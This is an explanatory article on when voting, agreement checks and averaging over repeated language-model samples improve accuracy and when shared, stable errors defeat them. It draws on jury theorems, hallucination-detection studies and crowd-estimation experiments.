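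The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a jury choosing between two options, one of them correct. Each juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the jury grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

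Most questions to a language model have more than two possible answers, and a voter's chance of being right may be well below one half. List and Goodin (2001) prove in *Epistemic Democracy* that the right option can still win if each voter is more likely to choose it than any single wrong one. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the right option and 35% and 25% chances of choosing two wrong ones, the right option wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, 69% with 101 and about 97% with 1,001.

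The model's samples meet the theorem's independence condition but not its competence condition, because the right answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 35%. Drawing more independent samples cannot fix this. List and Goodin note that in the two-option case, when voters are more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters favors the wrong answer as strongly as it would otherwise favor the right one.

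The independence and competence conditions are hard to satisfy at once, even for a model that is right on most questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty with jurors who all hear the same witness. Across trials, the jurors may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated because a convincing liar misleads all of them. Within a single trial, the shared evidence is fixed and their remaining errors may be independent, but if the witness is lying, each juror is probably wrong. For a language model, the question and the training data take the place of the witness. Fixing the question makes the samples independent, but the model then has to be competent on that particular question.

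The accuracy of votes over a whole set of questions can therefore rise and then fall. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out which patterns are possible for questions with two answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model is right 80% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, so single samples are right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of five raises this to 63%, because accuracy on the easier questions rises faster than accuracy on the harder ones falls. With more votes the losses outweigh the gains, and by 51 votes accuracy is back to about 60%. In the limit, voting is right on exactly those questions where the model gives the correct answer more than half the time.

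### Mean, median and mode

An absurd answer affects the mean, the median and the mode differently. Suppose the truth is again 400 and a model gives nine answers: 390, 420, 450, 450, 480, 520, 610, 760 and 5,200. The last looks like 520 with an extra zero. The mean is about 1,031, which is higher than eight of the nine answers. The median, the middle answer in order of size, is 480. The mode, the most common answer, is 450.

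If the absurd value had been 52,000, the mean would have been 6,231, while the median and mode would not have changed. Without the absurd value, the mean would be 510 and the median 465. The mean is still higher because the remaining answers have a longer tail above the median than below it.

All three summaries are too high even then, because nearly all the answers are. A median is close to the truth only if about as many answers fall below the truth as above it, and here one is below and eight are above. It reduces the effect of a few extreme values, but it can't correct the error when most answers are wrong in the same direction. The mode is the least stable of the three for numbers, since its value of 450 depends on two matching answers. If one of them had been 455, there would have been no mode. Models may also produce round numbers more often, which makes those numbers more likely to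 be the mode for reasons unrelated to the truth.

With skewed answers, larger samples do not bring the three summaries together, because each settles on a different number. Which one is closest to the truth depends on the question. The median is less precise than the mean when answers are symmetrical and free of extreme values. If they are normally distributed, it needs about 57% more samples for the same precision. The mean is also more accurate in some real collections of estimates. Francis Galton used the median to summarize guesses from a contest to judge the weight of an ox, but Reia and Fontanari (2020) point out in *Wisdom of crowds* that the mean was much closer. Douven (2026) likewise found in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the mean was more accurate than the median when 15 language models estimated the probabilities of future events. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, though, so no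 single answer could distort the mean as badly as 5,200 does here.

### Many questions instead of many samples

The averages discussed so far combine answers to one question. People also add up or average answers to different questions, as when a model fills in a table and an analyst computes the total. Errors in these totals and averages cancel under different conditions.

Suppose a table has 1,000 cells, each with a true value of 400. The model reads 800 of them correctly and invents the other 200, and the invented values average 520, which is 30% too high. The total is then about 424,000, or 6% above the true 400,000, because only a fifth of the cells are invented and a fifth of 30% is 6%. In a table of 10,000 cells with the same share of inventions, the total is also about 6% too high.

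A larger table reduces the random part of the error. If the invented values have a standard deviation of 150, that part is about 1.7% of the total for 100 cells, 0.5% for 1,000 and 0.2% for 10,000. So the larger the table, the more consistently the total is about 6% too high. The excess would be larger if the model tended to invent the cells with the highest true values, and smaller if it tended to invent the lowest. Asking for each cell a hundred times and averaging the replies would not remove the excess either, because the average for an invented cell would only get closer to 520.

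Adding across questions can, however, remove errors that repeated sampling leaves in place. If a model always puts one cell 120 too high and another 120 too low, sampling either cell again reproduces its error, but the two errors cancel in the total. The bias in a total depends on the average bias across all its cells, so stable errors do no harm to the total if they have no common direction. But we have no general reason to expect that, and the invented references in Yin's audit leaned in one direction.

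A correct total can also hide errors in the parts. Suppose the invented cells run 30% high for cities and 30% low for villages, with equal numbers of each. The national total is right, but the difference between cities and villages is off by twice the error in either group. Hou and Wang describe the same effect in simulated surveys, where errors in who the simulated respondents are can offset errors in how they answer, so that the population average looks accurate while the differences between groups are distorted.

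Benchmark testers also have to choose between more questions and more samples. Bay and Yearick calculate that for estimating a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, 10,000 attempts at each problem carry about as much information as two independent attempts. After a couple of attempts per problem, the remaining budget is better spent on new problems, though this doesn't help someone who wants the right answer to one particular problem.

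### Why more spread does not mean less error

Advocates of combining opinions often cite an identity that Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. For any set of estimates:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the estimates − spread

Spread here means the average squared difference between the estimates and their mean. Each estimate's error is the error of the mean plus that estimate's difference from the mean. Those differences add up to zero, so the average squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the spread.

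The mean's squared error can therefore never exceed the average squared error of the estimates. A more varied set of estimates doesn't necessarily give a more accurate mean, even though the formula subtracts the spread, because the average squared error usually grows with the spread. In the running example, the average squared error of a very large set of samples is 36,900 and the spread is 22,500, which leaves 14,400, or 120². Now suppose that a higher temperature doubles the standard deviation to 300 and leaves the average at 520. The spread rises to 90,000, the average squared error rises to 104,400, and the difference is still 14,400. With only a hundred samples, the mean's root-mean-square error rises slightly, from about 121 to about 124.

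Spread can also rise while the mean becomes much less accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which the spread rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error of the mean becomes more than forty times as large.

Reia and Fontanari looked for the supposed benefit of spread in forecasts of US economic output that professional economists made between 1968 and 2019, with an average of about 37 forecasters each time. They found that larger spread went with larger errors in the group's mean. One likely reason is that both increase when the outcome is harder to forecast. Forecasts a year ahead were about four times as dispersed as forecasts for the current quarter, and their errors were about three times as large. The mean beat most forecasters in less than 70% of cases. This is consistent with the identity, because a few very bad forecasts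 can raise the average error far above that of a typical forecaster.

Douven separates spread from weak correlation between errors, which is the property that does help. Two sets of estimates can be equally spread out on a given question even if errors tend to coincide across many questions in one set and not in the other. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) points out that the correlation can even be negative. Suppose two unbiased estimators each have a standard deviation of 150. If their errors are independent, their mean has a standard deviation of about 106. If the correlation is −0.5, so that one tends to be too high when the other is too low, it is 75. Raising the temperature of a single model doesn't produce negative correlation, because each new sample is drawn independently around the same centre.

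## Voting and agreement checks on one model's answers

Voting among one model's answers became a standard technique after Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* how much it improved arithmetic. In this method, called self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times (40 in the main experiments), writing out its reasoning before each final answer. A program then ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer.

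On a set of grade-school maths problems, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 56.5% with a single response at temperature zero and 74.4% with voting. On a set of algebra questions, voting raised its accuracy from 35.8% to 48.3%. The method needs no extra training or labelled answers. In arithmetic, it helped large models more than small ones.

### Why a vote suits reasoning better than recall

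One of the maths problems is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. A model can subtract 3 and then 4, or add them and subtract 7, and either way it gets 9 eggs and $18. Different mistakes lead to different wrong amounts. Forgetting the baking gives $26, forgetting breakfast $24, and forgetting the price $9. If 40% of responses reach $18 and no wrong amount gets more than 10%, a vote among 40 responses nearly always returns $18, even though 60% of responses are wrong.

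A model recalling a single fact, such as a person's birthday, has no separate lines of reasoning that could lead to the same correct answer. If it learned nothing about the date in training, there is no reason for the correct date to come up more often than any other.

Voting also adds little when the model is recalling a short answer, because a temperature of zero already gives roughly the model's most likely answer. Voting can help more with reasoning, where the most likely chain of steps may end in a wrong answer while several less likely chains lead to the right one. Voting adds up the probability of all the chains that reach the same answer.

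PaLM's results fit this account. Without voting, it scored 79.0% on both SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA, which depends more on general knowledge. Voting raised its SVAMP score to 86.6% but its CommonsenseQA score only to 80.7%.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues ran a more direct test, giving multiplication problems to 50 copies of Llama 3 70B. The copies' vote was more accurate than a single response when the model could show its working, but not when it was told to reply with only a number.

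The group could also abstain if too few copies agreed. In the experiment where the copies answered without showing their working, a stricter agreement threshold raised accuracy on the answers given from 61% to 88%. Agreement therefore helped to identify which products to withhold, although it had not helped to find the right one.

### Agreement as a detector

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) was an early detector built on this idea. It samples several passages in response to the same prompt and checks whether the others support each sentence of the first. It needs no search engine and no access to the model's internals. On 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, it outperformed methods that relied on the model's token probabilities. The best version used a language model to make the comparisons, which took a lot of computation.

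Any such check needs a rule for when two answers agree. A word-by-word comparison would treat "3 July" and "He was born on July 3rd" as different, so semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

The procedure starts with ten answers to the same question, sampled at temperature 1. A second language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

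semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all the groups. If five of the ten answers give a birthday as 3 July, three give 15 June and two give 1 January, the three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, which add up to an entropy of 1.03. Ten identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different dates would give the maximum of 2.30. The operator picks a threshold and treats any question whose entropy exceeds it as likely to produce a confabulation. The standard version also uses the model's token probabilities, but this version, which only counts answers, performs about equally well.

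The entropy formula does not use the correct answer, so ten answers have an entropy of 0.33 whether nine are right and one is wrong, or one is right and the other nine repeat the same wrong answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six models on five sets of questions. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

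Some false alarms come from how the method groups answers. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups and flagged the question, although they do not conflict.

Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. They used the entropy of these answers and the original claim, taken together, as the warning score. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

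### Two answers to each of 4,326 questions

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models with a check that requires much less computation. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know".

The published results include each model's accuracy and a score that deducts one point for every error. The incorrect rate is the accuracy minus this score. The table shows the results before and after the check, as percentages of all questions.

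| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models. It also lowered the share of correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points, because a model that gives the right answer once may give a different one the next time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. For GPT-5, the threshold is a quarter.

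The agreement check removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers. Without any check, the model had already declined to answer a third of the questions, probably those on which its answers would have varied most. If so, a model that abstains well has less to gain from an agreement check, because its remaining errors are more likely to recur each time it answers.

Agreement between two answers did not guarantee that they were correct. Of the answers given after the check, 13% were wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5.

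*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that earlier studies showed that consistent errors exist but did not measure what share of all errors passes an agreement check. In these results, when two answers are compared, that share is about a third for three of the models and two-thirds for Claude Opus 4.5.

More samples would have caught some of the errors that passed the agreement check, because the models would not have repeated all of them every time. A false answer that appears in 60% of a model's samples will appear in both of two samples 36% of the time, but in all of ten samples only 0.6% of the time. The share of questions with errors that passed the check, 9% to 20%, is therefore roughly an upper limit on how often these models repeated one false answer every time.

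SimpleQA's faulty questions could account for up to 3 of Gemini 3 Pro's 9 percentage points. If a question's reference answer is wrong, a model that repeatedly gives the true answer passes the agreement check but is marked wrong.

Under the open rubric with no penalty for errors, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This raised accuracy by only one or two points, for example from 71% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 50% to 51% for GPT-5. On recall questions, a second answer was far more useful for deciding when to abstain than for finding the right answer.

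### How common stable errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter test. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning, they called the result a self-consistent error, the most extreme form of stable error.

They then compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

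The next table gives AUROC scores for four kinds of detector, tested on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the science questions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict errors from a model's internal activity.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
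| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary and the worst at detecting errors that repeat, called self-consistent errors. On the four models Tan and colleagues tested, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to be rated safer than right ones. The low scores follow largely from how self-consistent errors are defined, because these errors all barely vary, while some correct answers do vary.

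The drop in the other three rows is more informative because none of those methods compares samples. It suggests that a stable error also resembles a correct answer in the model's token probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in its internal activity. The probe still did much better than chance, so the internal activity contains some information about the error even when every sample repeats it. Adding a probe on a second model's activity raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87.

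The share of errors that repeat depends heavily on the task. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counted how often all the samples for a hallucinated answer fell into one group, which makes semantic entropy zero. The proportion ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial documents. A supplied document may make the samples alike because every sample starts from the same text. On six of the seven question sets, token probabilities still showed more uncertainty for these hallucinations than for correct answers.

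*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored 0.58, while probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. The test used five samples per question, half as many as Farquhar and colleagues used, but more samples would not help much where a model nearly always repeats the misconception.

The rate of stable errors also depends on temperature. *HACK* (2025) found hallucinations with low semantic entropy at temperature 1 and more of them at 0.5, so some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent at 0.5 would probably have varied at 1. A published rate is hard to interpret without the temperature and the number of samples.

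### Whether better models repeat their errors more

Tan and colleagues' comparison suggests that stronger models do repeat the same wrong answer more often, at least as a share of all their errors. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a weak model that lacks a fact guesses almost at random, while a stronger one makes a more educated guess and so tends to repeat it. They proposed this to explain why strong models gained more from being combined with other models, but did not test it separately.

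*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with themselves, with and without written reasoning, because larger and smaller models differ in many ways besides ability. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each problem in each mode and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, turning reasoning on raised that probability from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. It rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks.

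With reasoning, the models' wrong answers scattered less widely, so on problems where fewer than half of the samples were correct, a vote was more likely to settle on a single wrong answer. But reasoning also reduced the share of such problems from 37% to 14% on average. In a wider comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models on MATH-500, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

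*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that applied medical concepts more consistently were also more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, after controlling for their scores on medical benchmarks. Within any one model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would occur. The finding could therefore help a buyer compare models, but not decide which of a chosen model's answers to check.

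### Wrong majorities on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how reliable a strong majority is. In a university course, 53 participants each sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, totaling 265,000 answers. Many of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

Majority answers were more often correct when agreement was higher, but the relationship was weak. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority was still wrong 48% of the time. The cheaper GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions, though its answers agreed less often. When at least 80% of the mini model's answers agreed, its error rate was 28% with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and 39% without them.

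Participants wrote their own prompts, so the study also shows whether the errors depended on the wording. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked. Most questions had only two or three participants, so other prompts might have avoided some of these errors. Ding also found that part of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions in the list, which would not arise in a question without options.

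GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model that did not use a separate reasoning stage. A smaller check found similar overconfidence in three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, so the pattern is not limited to one company's models. The 48% figure applies to one model on very hard questions, and agreement on easier questions should be more reliable.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how voting changes the chance of a correct answer on each of the same science questions. Voting over 64 samples lowered that chance on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

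The two results are compatible because the losses are mostly small and some of the gains are large. If the right option appears in 15% of samples and a wrong one in 60%, voting over many samples reduces the chance of success from 15% to almost nothing. If the right option appears in 45% and the most popular wrong one in 30%, voting raises the chance from 45% to nearly 100%, which offsets the loss on more than three questions of the first kind.

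One precaution is to draw a few samples first and take a larger vote only when they disagree. Bahuguna tried this with eight samples, accepting the majority answer if it had at least 75% of the votes and otherwise voting among 64. Accuracy was almost the same as with 64 votes every time, at 36.8% for Qwen. The rule saved computation but did not prevent the harmful votes. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the majority was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

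### Right answers that lose the vote

Sometimes a model produces the right answer, but too rarely for it to win a vote among the model's answers. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, measured this on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On the 2025 problems, Qwen3-1.7B was right in 35.7% of single attempts. A vote among eight attempts was right 45.9% of the time, but at least one of the eight was right 61.4% of the time. In about 15% of cases, the correct answer was among the eight but lost the vote.

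To recover some of these answers, the researchers trained a second copy of the model to read all eight solutions, correct mistakes and write a final solution. It reached 50.0%, closing about a quarter of the gap between the vote and the 61.4%. Its advantage was greatest when even the most popular answer had few votes. Models built to score mathematical solutions did worse than the plain vote, at about 40%.

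This approach depends on the answer containing something to check, such as the steps in a solution to a competition problem. A date on its own has no steps to check, which may be why choosing between two answers added so little in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. The training also requires problems with known answers, which can be produced in large numbers for mathematics but are harder to collect for obscure facts.

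Giving confident answers more weight, which could let a correct minority win, has shown no reliable advantage over a plain vote. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that weighting responses by their probability gave 74.1% on the grade-school problems, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. Althoubi tried seven kinds of confidence weighting with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. Weighting changed the result for only 1.5% of problems. One of the confidence signals, a high probability for the final answer, was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off but with errors when it was on.

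### Training a model on its own majority

Some developers now use votes to train models as well as to choose answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers a question many times, a program treats the majority answer as correct, and further training makes the model more likely to give that answer. The method is attractive when no labelled data is available, and it has improved scores on reasoning tests.

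Training a model on its own majority answers can also turn a narrow wrong majority into a stable error. Suppose a false answer appears in 45% of samples and the right one in 35%. As *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, training then rewards only the responses that contain the false answer, so its lead grows in the next round. Eventually the model may give almost no other answer. Before training, the disagreement among samples would have warned a user, but an agreement check run afterwards would find nothing wrong. The paper also finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the risk is greatest on the questions where a model most needs to improve.

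Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a majority vote can mislead the training. The most common answer in a small sample may not be the one the model gives most often overall, or the model's most common answer may itself be false. Drawing more samples helps only with the first problem.

They conclude that the second problem generally can't be identified without outside information, and they designed their method to address the first. The method makes training more cautious on questions where the vote is split. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it still treats a false answer with a large majority as reliable and doesn't make training more cautious in that case.

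*Tool Verification* brings in outside information by giving more weight to responses that pass a check with an external tool. For a calculation, the tool can be a program that repeats the arithmetic. Checking a birthday would require a document that records it.

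## Averaging one model's numerical estimates

A mean or median can fall between a model's answers, whereas a vote can only return one of them. This lets estimates that are too high cancel estimates that are too low. But often all the estimates fall on the same side of the truth, and then their errors can't cancel.

### What repeated estimates look like

Some models give widely different estimates when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, how many standard marbles fill a one-cup measure. In 30 samples it gave 30 different numbers, from 0 to 73,384. The correct number, which the researchers found by filling a cup, is 62. In the sample with the largest estimate, the model took the cup to be more than 250 times its actual size.

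Other models' answers vary less than people's. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model sampled at a temperature of 1 rated people's ability on a numerical scale. In one condition it gave the top rating every time, though human ratings varied. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with people on two workplace questionnaires. The standard deviation of the median model's answers was 0.55 times the human figure on one questionnaire and 0.47 times on the other.

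Models also give some numbers more often than others, which is easiest to see when no answer is better than another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%. Models from five other families also gave certain numbers more often than others, including 73 and 47.

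In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated preferences for particular numbers directly from the probabilities assigned by 18 families of open-weight models, which avoids sampling error. In all 15 families that allowed a comparison, training a model to follow instructions made its choices less even. The instruction-trained Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of almost exactly 1 when asked for a number from 1 to 30 in a reply that had to begin with "Answer:".

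The trained models in Ansari's study almost never picked a multiple of 10 as a random number. In investment advice, however, models often use round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that 89% to 100% of the percentages that models recommended were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. Web search lowered the share to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 family. The numbers a model favours therefore depend on the task, so a list of suspicious numbers from one kind of task would be of little use in another.

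*Benford's Curse* (2025) reports a related bias in Mistral 7B, which generated small digits more often than large ones even in arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all digits equally. If a bias like this shifts every sample in the same direction, averaging the samples doesn't remove it.

### Thirty guesses at a cup of marbles

Chuang and colleagues tested several ways of combining scattered estimates. They used ten models from 2023 and 2024, all far behind current ones, and drew 30 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The first 15 questions asked how many marbles, M&Ms or US quarters fit into containers such as a shot glass or an Altoids tin. They also asked 230 university students these questions, and kept only the answers from those who knew both the object and the container well.

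They measured error as an estimate's distance from the true value, divided by the true value, so an estimate of 93 marbles for the cup has an error of 0.5. The table gives average errors over the 15 questions for the people and five of the models.

| | Median | Mode | Mean | One answer at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
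| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.57 | 28.1 | 80.4 | 12.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6 | 1,155 | 10,005 | 1,593 |

The median had the lowest error for all ten models. It removed the effect of the absurd values that badly distorted the mean for models such as GPT-3.5. GPT-4 produced fewer absurd values, and its median was only slightly more accurate than a single answer.

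The error was still large. Answering "zero" to every question would give an error of exactly 1.00, and the medians of five of the ten models, including GPT-4, did no better. This comparison is a little harsh, because the measure caps the error of an underestimate at 1.00 but has no cap for overestimates, but a median with an error that large is still of little use as an estimate.

The second set of questions was about quantities in 2024, after nearly all of the models' training data ended. Each question supplied an earlier figure, such as Ford's sales in the second quarter of 2023. The median's error was again low, between 0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the nine models tested, but repeating the earlier figure from each question would have given an average error of about 0.085. The low errors therefore show that the models stayed close to a number in the prompt, and are weak evidence of an ability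 to forecast.

A program can also mistake an abstention for an estimate, as one of these questions shows. When asked for Tesla's revenue in early 2024, Mistral 7B wrote in 9 of 30 samples that it could not answer, and gave 0 as its final number. Zero became the most common answer. The median was much closer to the true $21.3 billion, but it still included the nine refusals as very low estimates.

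In the third set, the models estimated Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state and Washington, D.C., given the results of earlier elections. Median errors were between 0.05 and 0.14. The mean did as well as the median for several models and slightly better for a few, probably because percentages leave less room for outliers than marble counts do. There were exceptions, such as Llama 2 7B, whose mean answer gave Harris more than 100% of the vote in several states.

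The forecasts leaned towards the Democrats however the researchers combined them. Llama 2 7B's single answers translated into 176 electoral votes for Donald Trump, and its medians of 30 samples translated into 194. He won 312, so taking the median closed 18 votes of a 136-vote gap.

The median mostly lost its advantage when Chuang and colleagues asked eight of the models for the Social Democrats' vote share in each German state in the 2025 election. It beat both the mode and the single answer for only one model, and its errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.11. The party fell from 25.7% nationally in 2021 to 16.4%, its worst result in the history of the federal republic. A forecast that repeated the 2021 result would have been 57% too high. If all the samples extrapolate from the same past results, their median will miss a collapse like that.

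### Tests of newer models

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much of the error in such estimates is shared. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the analysis covers 529 Fermi problems, which call for rough estimates. They averaged the estimates on a logarithmic scale, so that one ten times too high cancels one ten times too low.

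Averaging 30 answers reduced a typical model's error by 1.7%, and no model's by more than 5.4%. If each model's answers had been unbiased on every question, the same averaging would have reduced error by 74% to 79%. For the median model, about 91% of the variance in error across questions was common to all of its answers to the same question, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

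In practical terms, single answers were off by an average of 2.28 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 190. Averages of five were off by a factor of about 180. (The researchers capped each error at five orders of magnitude so that a few extreme answers would not dominate.)

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically at around two million. This pattern accounted for only about 17% of the error the models shared, so most of that error was specific to individual questions. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed little.

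More varied answers didn't help much either. In four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1 more than quadrupled the scatter but changed the error of a ten-answer average by about 1% at most. Letting five copies of a model read and revise one another's answers reduced the scatter by 93% but hardly changed the shared error, so the final answers agreed much more closely but were almost as wrong as before.

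Discussion can do more than this on some tasks. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) had models estimate the number of plastic disks in a jar from photographs. The average of 12 estimates that groups agreed on through discussion was much more accurate than the average of 36 individual estimates. Discussing a photograph may let models correct a bad counting method, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether this explains their different results.

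Fortuna and Bertalanič also repeated the container questions with 14 of their models. Averaging 30 answers reduced error by about 2% for the typical model and by 22% for gpt-oss-20b, which improved most. These gains are much smaller than those Chuang and colleagues found, partly because the measures differ. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured error on a logarithmic scale, where one estimate of 73,384 marbles adds far less error, so averaging has less to remove. They also used a lower temperature.

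The 15 models were fairly small and did no extended reasoning. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) tested three larger commercial models, which newer versions have since replaced, asking each model to estimate eight quantities 30 times each. For four of the quantities, the table shows the average error of a single estimate, then the error of the mean of all 30.

| Quantity and reference value | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
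|---|---|---|---|
| Units of blood donated per day (40,700) | 20% → 9% | 17% → 1% | 65% → 55% |
| Average yearly income worldwide ($11,428) | 19% → 14% | 29% → 20% | 13% → 6% |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway ($450 billion) | 135% → 126% | 421% → 403% | 42% → 41% |
| Amazon's average share price in 2024 ($184.63) | 18% → 16% | 26% → 26% | 23% → 23% |

For the share price, the models received rounded prices from earlier years but not the company's name. Claude's error was 22.55% both before and after averaging. Averaging reduces error only when some estimates are too high and others too low, and all 30 of these were too low. Gemini's estimates of blood donations fell on both sides of the reference value, and their mean was within about 1% of it.

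Eight questions are too few to show how often each case occurs, and the reference values for the subway and some other quantities are themselves estimates. Still, the results show that averaging can help a strong model a great deal on one question and not at all on another.

Brenne and Meske first planned to ask about historical dates and celebrities' ages, which are common in studies of human crowds. They dropped these questions because the models recalled the answers or looked them up, so averaging would have changed very little.

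### A person's second guess

Psychologists have studied the same question in people, under the name "the crowd within". In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate facts about the world, then to guess again either in the same session or three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses gave a more accurate answer than either guess alone, but the gain was small. The average of two guesses from the same session was as accurate as averaging the guesses of 1.11 different people, and a three-week gap raised that to 1.32 people.

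The 1.11 is close to Fortuna and Bertalanič's figure of 1.1 for 30 answers from a model. The two are only loosely comparable, because different people also share some errors, while the model figure is a count of hypothetical answers whose errors are independent across questions.

The delay probably helps because people forget their first guess and think of different facts the second time. Each sample from a language model starts from the same prompt with no record of the others, so waiting three weeks would change nothing unless the developer updated the model in the meantime. Arbuzov treats one person's repeated judgments as having the same bias but new noise each time, which describes repeated sampling from a language model even better.

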